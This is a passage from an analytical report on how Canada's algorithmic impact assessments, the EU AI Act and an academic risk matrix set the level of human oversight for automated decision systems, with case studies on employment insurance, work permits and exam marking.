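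There is still a good case for rewarding mitigation. Clients face the risk that remains after safeguards, and a system is less dangerous if staff have tested it for bias and monitor it for changes in performance. A human reviewer can also add less when a system makes fewer errors. If safeguards could never lower the score, departments would have less reason to go beyond the minimum. The reward is also limited, because the threshold is demanding, the deduction never lowers a system by more than one level, and a system with a raw score of 100 or more stays under the human-decision rule however good its mitigation is.

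That argument works only if the mitigation reduces errors or their consequences, and the score is a poor test of whether it does. In the 2025 question list, some mitigation questions cover measures that plausibly reduce them, such as monitoring the system's performance over time. Others cover records, such as whether the audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision, or publicity, such as whether a testing procedure is public. These are worthwhile, but publishing a document about testing will not prevent a wrong refusal. Points from one kind of measure can make up for missing points from another, and the deduction is the same whether or not the measures address the system's main danger.

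The government could keep the incentive and avoid this side effect by using the raw score to determine who makes the final decision and the reduced score to set lesser duties, such as training.

Under the Canadian rules, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not change the level, which guards against circular reasoning. A department that puts officers in charge of final decisions because its system is at Level III cannot then claim that the officers have brought it down to Level II. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level.

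### When nobody knows the answer

Departments have to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they may not know much about the finished system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but on risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

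A single answer can change a system's level. Several risk questions in the published assessments described below were worth four points each. A system with a raw score of 88 under full information is at Level III, but if the team does not know the answer to one four-point question, the score falls to 84 and the system is at Level II.

Later steps should correct some of this. Departments must complete the assessment again before the system is used, publish the final results, and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The 2025 question list also has an "unsure" option for a few questions, including whether the training data could lead to discrimination, and anyone who picks it must explain why. From Level II upwards, outside experts review the project. They examine both the impact assessment and the system's technical soundness, according to a peer review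 guide from the Government of Canada (2025).

Level I systems need no peer review, though, so a project that reaches Level I partly because of unknown answers skips review by the people best placed to question them. It would be safer to tell departments to choose the highest-scoring option when a risk is unknown, which would give them a reason to find out.

### Employment insurance: closing files without an officer

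Canada's *Open Government Portal* holds the published assessments, which range from an analytics project for visitor records to a border agency's smartphone app with facial recognition. Each assessment includes the department's answers and usually the points for each answer, so an outsider can check how the department arrived at its impact level.

One of them concerns employment insurance. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a late record from an employer, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. Since 2013 this has created about 300,000 tasks a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a machine-learning model for claims that have ended or gone dormant. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then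 close the tasks with no predicted change and give officers the ones more likely to affect the benefit.

The raw score was 30, which put the model at Level I. The department's 29 mitigation points were too few for a deduction. The score appears to use the scale from an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, two or three points short of Level II.

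Of those 30 points, 18 came from questions about data. The department rated the impact on rights, health, economic interests and the other areas as "little to no", which added one point each. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, which is debatable for people who have claimed unemployment benefits. Answering "yes" would probably have brought the score to Level II, which requires peer review but does not require an officer to decide each case.

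The explanations for the ratings are weak. The department used the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for other work, to justify three ratings: that the effects are reversible and brief, that the effect on rights is minimal, and that the effect on equality and privacy is minimal. The paragraph explains why the department wants the model but doesn't support any of these ratings.

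It was more specific about economic interests. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%, and described the worst case as a claimant who was owed more money but whose file the model classed as unchanged. The 90% could mean two things. If 90% of the files the model classes as unchanged really are unchanged, then 10,000 of every 100,000 closures are wrong, some at the claimant's expense. If the model instead finds 90% of the truly unchanged files, the figure isn't enough to work out how many closures are wrong.

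Two forms of human oversight remain. Officers recalculate a claim if the client makes an inquiry, and staff spot-check randomly chosen files that the model classes as unchanged. Inquiries are a weak safeguard because someone whose benefit stays the same has little reason to suspect that it should have gone up. Spot checks are better because a random sample of 500 closed files would measure an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points, which is enough to show whether the model is fit for use. However, they correct only the errors in the sample, and the department did not report how many files it checks.

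Level I may still be the right result. If officers had to examine every file, they would spend time on many that need no change, and underpaid claimants would wait longer. But whether this justifies Level I depends on the size and number of the missed payments, and neither affects the score directly.

The department described the model as partial automation, which added two points. That description fits the files that officers work through, but when the model causes the department to close a file, no officer makes a decision unless the client calls or the file is in the sample.

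### Work permits: a tool that can approve but not refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) took a different approach with two tools for work-permit applications from people already in the country. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the tools use rules written by staff, with no machine learning. They pick out routine applications and can confirm that the applicant is eligible, but they cannot find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. More complex applications go to officers for ordinary processing. For routine applications, an officer still checks admissibility, which covers matters such as security, and makes the final decision.

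The raw score was 52, or 41% on what appears to be the same 126-point scale. This put the tools at Level II, and they would have needed 12 more points to pass 50%. IRCC acknowledged that the stakes were very high, that the area was under intense public scrutiny and that the tools made assessments requiring judgment. These three answers added 11 points. Yet IRCC rated the impact on rights, economic interests and every other area as "little to no", reasoning that the tools can only help an applicant.

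Limiting a system to approvals is a sensible way to match automation to risk when a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. Someone wrongly refused can lose a job and the right to stay. A wrong finding of eligibility also does harm by undermining the immigration rules, but here an officer still has a chance to notice it. The limit is built into the software, so it applies even when an officer is busy and might not read carefully.

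IRCC also justified its low impact ratings by saying that officers make all the final decisions. This reasoning is close to circular. If the officers' involvement helps keep the tools at Level II, the rating relies on a safeguard that Level II does not require. IRCC could not quietly remove the officers, because it would have to update the assessment if it changed what the tools do. Even so, the ratings would be easier to trust if they described the tools' effects without the officers.

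In this case IRCC provides more oversight than its impact level requires. The extra oversight is still useful because officers check admissibility, which the tools do not do.

The remaining danger is that the sorting influences officers' decisions. They receive a spreadsheet showing how the tools classified each application, and may treat a "complex" label as a warning about the applicant. IRCC recognises this as automation bias. It trains officers to ignore the classification when they decide, and the user manual states that the categories give no guidance on risk. IRCC also monitors whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tools. This comparison is most informative if officers cannot see the tools' findings, because seeing them may influence officers to agree. It also covers only approvals. To find out whether the label leads to more refusals, IRCC could hide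 it for a random share of complex applications and compare their refusal rate with that of the rest.

### What the public can see of human discretion

Published assessments show what departments planned, but contain much less about what officers do once a system is running. In November 2025 the government released a register of its AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all of the entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted the systems by user, developer and stage of development, then coded the descriptions for the role of the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the people who use it.

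Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use, mainly to make work more efficient. The entries described technical functions but systematically obscured the discretion and training that people need to operate the systems, and how those people deal with uncertain outputs. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as a source of decisions that people may contest.

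The label "internal" can mislead here. IRCC's officers use the work-permit spreadsheet, but the decisions concern applicants. Many internal tools, however, play no part in an administrative decision, so the directive does not apply to them and a missing account of human review may not matter.

Das and colleagues examined only the register's text, not the systems in use, so people may review a system's output even where its entry omits human review. The register was also an early version, which the Government of Canada compiled from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The government plans to improve it after consulting the public.

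Some of the missing information should already exist. The impact assessments record each system's impact level and whether its operators log overrides, and the 2025 question list also covers training on automation bias. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's capabilities, data sources, vendor and primary users, but not its impact level or who can overrule it. If the register included the level, readers could look up the expected oversight for any system that the directive covers. To compare it with actual oversight, they would also need the number of decisions, the number of overrides, and the results of checks on the decisions that nobody overrode.

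## The EU AI Act's rule that oversight be commensurate with risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Like Canada's directive, it ties human oversight to risk, but lawmakers did most of the rating themselves by defining high-risk uses of AI in Article 6 and an annexed list. Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

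Nobody has to comply with the oversight rules yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

### Sorting uses into high-risk or not

Article 6, in the European Commission's online text, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes assessing people's creditworthiness, ranking job applicants, marking students' work and judging eligibility for public benefits.

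Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) identify this purpose from the instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot is high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising promotes such uses. A deployer who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can become responsible for the provider's duties.

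This method is quick, and a provider cannot lower the rating by collecting mitigation points, as a Canadian department can. But it is coarse. If a university uses one program to mark a weekly quiz worth 1% of the grade and another to mark the final exam, both are probably high-risk, because Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes. The classification does not depend on how often either program errs or how many students it marks, so any difference in oversight between them has to come from Article 14.

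Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, but other laws may require human involvement in the rest. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similar effects, though the right has many exceptions.

### Exemptions and the human's role

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) describes four kinds of task that can qualify a system for this exemption, and the system needs to fit only one of them.

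| Qualifying task | A possible example at a university |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting uploaded exam scripts by course |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the spelling in an examiner's feedback |
| Detecting departures from earlier decision patterns | Flagging a batch of marks that is much harsher than usual |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating an essay before an examiner marks it |

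The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

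Some of these tasks assume that a person has already made the assessment. But the law firms Arthur Cox and Hogan Lovells explain that, under the draft guidelines, human oversight alone cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. This rules out the simplest form of a circular argument, in which a company cites its human reviewer as proof that it needs no reviewer. A program that proposes exam marks stays high-risk even if a lecturer approves every mark, but a spelling corrector can be exempt, with or without human review, because its task gives it almost no influence on the mark.

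The pattern detector is a harder case. It must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review". This could mean that the software may lead an examiner to change a mark if someone properly reviews the change. The exemption would then depend on the quality of the review, but the Act would set no standard for that review because Article 14 does not cover exempt systems. A provider that uses this exemption should at least record who will do the review and what they will look at.

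### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below are for a lecturer who oversees a program that proposes exam marks.

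| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The lecturer knows that the program is unreliable on very short essays, and can see a sudden run of low marks. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders warn the lecturer against accepting marks out of habit. |
| Interpret the output correctly | The lecturer knows whether "62, low confidence" calls for a second look. |
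| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The lecturer can replace any mark. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The lecturer can halt a batch before students see their results. |

The Act requires these abilities but doesn't set a routine for using them. The lecturer must be able to change any mark but doesn't have to read every essay, so both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight could comply. Human-out-of-the-loop operation would be hard to reconcile with the power to override an output "in any particular situation", so the list sets a minimum for high-risk systems.

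Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), argue that the list as a whole presumes almost superhuman overseers, who can monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system they may not fully understand, so oversight could become a formality.

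This would be a fair description of the law if authorities accepted a provider's paperwork as proof. But Article 14 requires providers to design systems that enable people to do these things. If competent lecturers with enough time still cannot spot the marking program's errors, that is evidence against the program's design. Much will depend on whether authorities ask for tests with real overseers.

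### How provider and deployer share the work

Before sale, the provider identifies the oversight measures the system needs, builds some into the system where technically feasible, and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26, in the European Commission's online text, requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Beyond these duties, they are free to organise their own staff and resources.

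For exam marking, the provider might build a screen that shows each essay beside its proposed mark, and instruct the university to have a lecturer check every mark near the pass line. The university would then choose the lecturers, train them and give them time to do the checks.

The provider has to fit the measures to the context of use, but the deployer knows that context better. Only the university knows that each lecturer has two eight-hour days to check 400 essays, or 2.4 minutes per essay. Article 26 does not expressly require the university to assess whether the provider's measures are still adequate under those conditions. The "necessary support" that the university must give its overseers could include enough time, but the Act does not specify how much.

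Poland's public employment service shows how much these conditions matter. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, as Article 26 would require. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

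### Two people for a biometric match

The Act fixes a specific level of oversight only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned fans, at least two trained employees would each have to confirm a match before the stadium turned the fan away.

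The value of the second person depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose each employee accepts 20% of false matches. Both will accept only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the second always agrees with the first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows what the other decided. The word "separately" suggests parallel review, though the Act does not explicitly forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's answer.

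Adding a second reviewer also means more true matches are rejected. If each employee wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, two working independently will reject nearly 10%, because either can block a match. This trade-off is reasonable where a false match would do more harm than a missed one.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a set of slides for a Council of Europe network, reproduces the exception and adds "[???!!!]" after the word "disproportionate". There is a practical case for some flexibility, since a patrol may have no second trained officer available and a suspect may leave while the first officer waits. But this supports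 an exception only for urgent cases, and the current one can cover a whole field.

Other safeguards still apply when police use a system to search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output, but neither rule requires a second reviewer.

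### No scale from risk to oversight

For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 lists three factors (risk, autonomy and context) but does not specify how much oversight any combination of them requires. It has no equivalent of Canada's impact levels, or even of Singapore's partly filled matrix.

The university should presumably oversee the final exam more closely than the quiz. A lecturer could approve every exam mark and check a sample of quiz marks, or check samples of both, with a larger sample for the exam. Oversight rises with risk under either plan, but "commensurate" does not specify how much oversight is required, so the text of Article 14 does not settle whether the second plan is enough.

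The factors can also conflict. If the quiz program publishes marks by itself while the exam program only proposes them, the quiz program has more autonomy but the exam program carries more risk. The Act does not specify which factor should weigh more. Anyone checking a deployment against the Act therefore has to argue for a level of oversight, and a regulator may later disagree.

### Standards and guidelines still in progress

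Some of the missing detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard, authorities presume that any system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, when the briefing was last updated, they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

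The German standards institute DIN published the draft CEN/CENELEC standard on human oversight in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance, and is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A standard with that scope may well help a provider design a good override button, but it is less likely to help a university decide how many exam marks to check.

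Two related drafts could also help. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. A common method for rating risk would make it easier to judge whether oversight matches the risk. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard, was open for comment until February 2026, but an international standard does not by itself carry the presumption of compliance.

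Outsiders have also had trouble following the work on the standards. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies operate (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's guidelines on classification are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May, and consultation ran until 23 July. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. These guidelines are not binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has yet to write separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Under the Digital Omnibus, these must also cover the deployer's duties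 in Article 26, so they are the most likely place to find an answer to the university's question.

### The data protection supervisor's checklist

In the meantime, the most concrete advice comes from the EDPS, though it is not an official interpretation of the Act. The conditions for effective oversight in its 2025 report largely match the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list. One is "fitting intentions", meaning that overseers try to reduce the risks.

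Articles 14 and 26 cover the other conditions reasonably well, but neither clearly covers this one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows why it matters. Staff could in theory override the automated notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy, and many passed them on without proper review. The EDPS also points to a Commission experiment in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A deployer could give its overseers training and formal authority but still set targets that discourage careful review.

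The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns this advice into items that an organisation can tick off. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions as a self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. Among other things, it asks whether:

- each operator has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight;
- operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal;
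- the organisation tracks how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system;
- staff regularly plant artificial errors and record how operators respond;
- more than one person independently reviews decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights.

Planted errors are especially useful because they give a direct estimate of *d*, the probability that a reviewer stops an error in time. If the university slips 50 wrong marks into a test batch and lecturers catch 30, the estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true figure could be lower. The university would also have to remove the planted errors before giving students their marks.

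The checklist is less helpful for choosing a level of oversight. It endorses oversight in proportion to risk, but only a few of its items, such as review by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, match controls to a degree of risk. The EDPS does set a useful limit on what oversight can justify by advising against putting a system into production while it still needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm.

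### Flexibility and uncertainty

The open wording has the same advantage as Singapore's. Article 14 covers medical devices, credit scoring, border checks and exam marking, and no single level of review would suit them all. The EDPS, which is not lenient about oversight, also holds that no one model fits every case. A general rule can stay in force while researchers learn more about which kinds of review work.

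Unclear requirements can harm both those who have to comply and the people the systems affect. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties and weaken the safeguards. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that this is enough. A careful company may instead pay for more review than it needs because it cannot tell how much is required. In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers link timely guidance and standards to a lower risk of the rules being interpreted differently across member states.

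Schwemer and Koivisto suggest shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review across EU technology laws, which lawmakers could then apply to particular sectors. These definitions would make the laws easier to compare, but would not establish how much review is enough. Worked examples would be more useful, and the draft classification guidelines offer a precedent by listing systems that are and are not high-risk. Guidelines on Article 14 could similarly describe adequate and inadequate oversight arrangements for, say, a weekly quiz and a final exam. Deployers could compare their own arrangements with these examples while remaining free to use others.

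### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the first high-risk duties, which were due to apply days later. Its stated reasons are late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for AI in products under EU safety law |
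| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where sector law already gives at least the same protection.

Systems already on the market get more time. Outside the public sector, the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. This exemption also applies to new copies of the same model. If a provider lawfully sells its first copy of an exam-marking program in November 2027, a private college could buy the unchanged program in 2029, and neither would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Whether the oversight rules apply would depend on the date of the first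 sale, even though the risk to students would be the same.

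## A 2025 proposal that maps AI influence and consequence to oversight

The EU's lawmakers listed the factors that should determine oversight but gave no scale for combining them. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes one for organisations in any sector. An organisation rates how much the AI influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, then uses a matrix to match the two ratings to one of three degrees of oversight. The proposal is academic and not binding.

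### The matrix and its three degrees of oversight

Influence is the weight of the AI's output relative to other evidence, such as test results, operational data or an expert's judgment. A program's score has high influence if a bank lends on the score alone, and lower influence if it is one of many things the bank considers. Consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision based on the output. To rate it, the organisation considers how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and how likely someone is to detect the error before it causes harm.

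| Influence of the AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

Kandikatla and Radeljić assign human-in-command to the highest risks, human-in-the-loop to "medium to medium-high" risks, and human-on-the-loop to "low- to medium-risk" applications. A medium rating, which three of the nine cells have, therefore falls under both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop.

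Those three cells have little in common. The online shop from Singapore's framework would be in one of them, because its software chooses the recommendations alone (high influence) but a bad one does little harm (low consequence). A program that contributes one minor piece of information to a decision about surgery would be in another. Human-in-the-loop oversight of the shop would require someone to approve every recommendation, which would be absurd. The proposal would be clearer if oversight depended on consequence, with human-in-the-loop for the cell where consequence is high, human-on-the-loop for the cell where it is low, and a judgment call only for the middle cell.

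Human-in-command is also hard to distinguish from human-in-the-loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić use "human-in-command" in its less common sense, where people keep primary authority over each decision and the AI only supports them. In their example, an AI predicts safety risks in a clinical trial, and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. Their example of human-in-the-loop is an AI that screens candidates for a trial, with a researcher who confirms its selections. In both cases a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A flow chart would not show outsiders the difference, which may be that a person in command forms their own view and uses the AI as one input, while a person in the loop approves a decision that the AI has drafted.

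### Loans, students and appointments

Kandikatla and Radeljić work through three scenarios.

| Scenario | Influence | Consequence | Rating | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model recommends whether a bank should approve a loan | High | High | High | Human-in-command |
| A model identifies students at risk of failing or dropping out | High | Medium | Medium-high | Human-in-the-loop |
| A program schedules patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Human-on-the-loop |

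In the worked scenario, a loan officer or risk manager at the bank reviews each recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. This person also controls when and how the bank uses the model, and can pause it if they find systematic bias. Elsewhere, however, Kandikatla and Radeljić write that credit approval typically requires human-in-the-loop review, which means the bank needs someone to approve each loan. The scenario also requires someone with the power to switch the model off, which few loan officers have.

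At the school or university, counsellors and teachers review the model's predictions before acting on them. They talk to the student and may learn of a family problem that the academic records don't show. The consequence is medium because a wrong prediction can demotivate or stigmatise a student and harm the institution's reputation. Kandikatla and Radeljić add that poor career advice could affect a student's long-term employment. An assessor who gave that more weight could rate the consequence as high, which would move the scenario to human-in-command.

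At the clinic, the program books appointments by itself while staff watch for anomalies. This arrangement is sensible, but the reasoning behind it is flawed. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the program's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions, but that reason concerns consequence, not influence. By their own definition, its influence should be high because nothing else determines when a patient comes in. High influence and low consequence give a medium overall rating, which could require the clinic to approve every booking.

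Kandikatla and Radeljić offer the scenarios as illustrations and did not test the framework in a bank, school or clinic. It is therefore unknown whether two assessors would give a scenario the same rating, or whether the recommended oversight would catch more errors.

### Where the matrix came from

The matrix comes from engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a computer model is credible enough for a particular use. It covers physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses on a hip implant. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the standard's main concepts for draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite both documents.

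The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It is nonbinding. FDA's drug centre describes it as a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that it was still a draft more than a year after comments closed in April 2025.

A company first defines the question it wants to answer and the AI's role in answering it. It then rates influence and consequence independently. FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

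Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home might have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, which makes the overall risk high.

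Drug B comes in vials, and an AI-based camera system checks how full each one is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, which lowers the AI's influence and makes the overall risk medium.

The rating determines how much evidence the company needs to show that the model is credible. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for full details of the model, its data, its training and its evaluation, and the model has to meet stricter performance criteria. For some low-risk models, FDA may ask for very little. FDA also says that the "level of oversight" by FDA, the company or others should be in proportion to risk, but it has no table that matches a rating to human-in-the-loop or any other arrangement, a step that Kandikatla and Radeljić added.

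FDA (2026) has since issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper similarly rates these devices by how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach and wants FDA to use it to inform risk management and expectations about evidence.

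### From evidence to oversight

One scale could reasonably work for both evidence and oversight. When an AI's output is the only basis for a serious decision, a mistake in that output can directly harm someone. Thorough testing beforehand and a capable reviewer afterwards both make that harm less likely.

But testing and review can partly replace each other, so a scale for one doesn't determine how much of the other is still needed. Suppose the company behind Drug A proves in a large study that its model almost never sends a high-risk participant home. The high rating has then served FDA's purpose of making the company produce that proof. Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's mapping, a doctor would still have to decide whether each participant can go home. This adds little for participants if the doctor sees only the same laboratory values as the model and interprets them no better.

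More review can also do harm, whereas more testing rarely makes a model worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić recognise that review can slow decisions in emergencies. They respond by making oversight proportionate to risk, but this puts the slowest form of oversight where the stakes are highest. For self-driving cars, they propose that a human confirm or control collision avoidance, but they don't consider whether a driver would have time.

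The rating also gets less scrutiny than in drug regulation. The FDA encourages companies to discuss a model's risk with it early, so it can object if a company rates its model too leniently. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend consulting regulators and other stakeholders, but nobody outside the organisation has to agree with the rating.

The matrix therefore indicates fairly well how much protection a use of AI needs in total, but not how much of it should come from a human reviewer, because that depends on what the reviewer can add.

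### How a reviewer can lower the rating

Using the matrix to set oversight is also circular. Kandikatla and Radeljić count expert judgment among the other evidence that reduces the AI's influence, so adding a human reviewer can lower the rating that determines whether the AI needs one. The table shows how this could happen with bank loans, where the consequence is high in every case.

| What the bank does | Influence of the AI | Rating | Oversight that the rating calls for |
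|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | High | High | Human-in-command |
| An officer decides, with the model's score as a minor input | Low | Medium | Human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop |
| The model decides while an officer monitors it | High | High | Human-in-command |

Kandikatla and Radeljić want organisations to repeat the assessment and adjust oversight as the system and its risks change. For example, a bank that plans to let the model decide alone gets a high rating and puts an officer in charge. When the bank repeats the assessment a year later, the officer's judgment counts as other evidence, so the rating falls to medium. The bank may now let the model decide while someone monitors it, but the rating goes back up once it does.

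The same thing can happen through the consequence rating. A reviewer makes it more likely that someone will detect an error before it does harm, and better detectability lowers the consequence.

FDA's vial example looks similar but is not circular, because the rating does not determine whether to keep the safeguard. Batch testing lowers the AI's influence, and the lower rating reduces the evidence the manufacturer needs about the AI. The batch testing itself stays, because it is part of the manufacturer's description of how it will use the AI. If the manufacturer stopped testing batches, that description would no longer be true and the rating would have to rise. FDA also asks companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so adding someone to check the model's output should not lower the consequence rating.

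The remedy is to rate the scenario first as if no one reviewed the AI's output. The bank's model would then stay at high risk whether or not an officer reviewed its output. The bank could still estimate the residual risk with the officer included and use that estimate to decide whether one officer is enough, but not to justify removing the officer.

Kandikatla and Radeljić appear to follow this rule in their scenarios, where they rate the influence of the loan and student models as high even though people review both. But they do not state the rule, and their definition of influence suggests the opposite.

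If an assessor leaves out everyone involved when rating the AI's influence, almost any AI that contributes to a decision becomes the only basis for it. Nearly every scenario then moves to the high-influence row of the matrix, which makes the rating useless. The assessor should therefore leave out people who only review the AI's output, but count those who produce evidence of their own. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić describe an AI that screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease, with a physician who also considers the patient's own account and a physical examination. If the physician would examine the patient anyway, and the clinic commits to keeping the examination whatever the rating, the examination is independent evidence and can lower the AI's influence. A physician who only looks at the AI's result and clicks "confirm" should not count.

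To check which of these happens in practice, the clinic could have physicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's result, then count how often they change it afterwards. If they nearly always switch to the AI's answer when the two differ, the AI's influence is high, regardless of the clinic's procedures. The EU's exemption for software that detects departures from earlier decisions needs a similar check.

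### Probability and detectability

Kandikatla and Radeljić give no rule for combining severity, probability and detectability into a single consequence rating, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance could both be rated medium. They don't rate the components separately in any of the three scenarios.

A single rating can also hide differences between the errors of one system. If the bank's model wrongly approves a loan, the bank will eventually notice because the borrower stops paying. If the model wrongly refuses one, the bank may never find out, because the applicant goes elsewhere. Someone would have to look for wrongful refusals, for example by re-examining a random sample of refused applications. An assessor who rates the consequence of "an incorrect decision" as high has no reason to treat the two errors differently.

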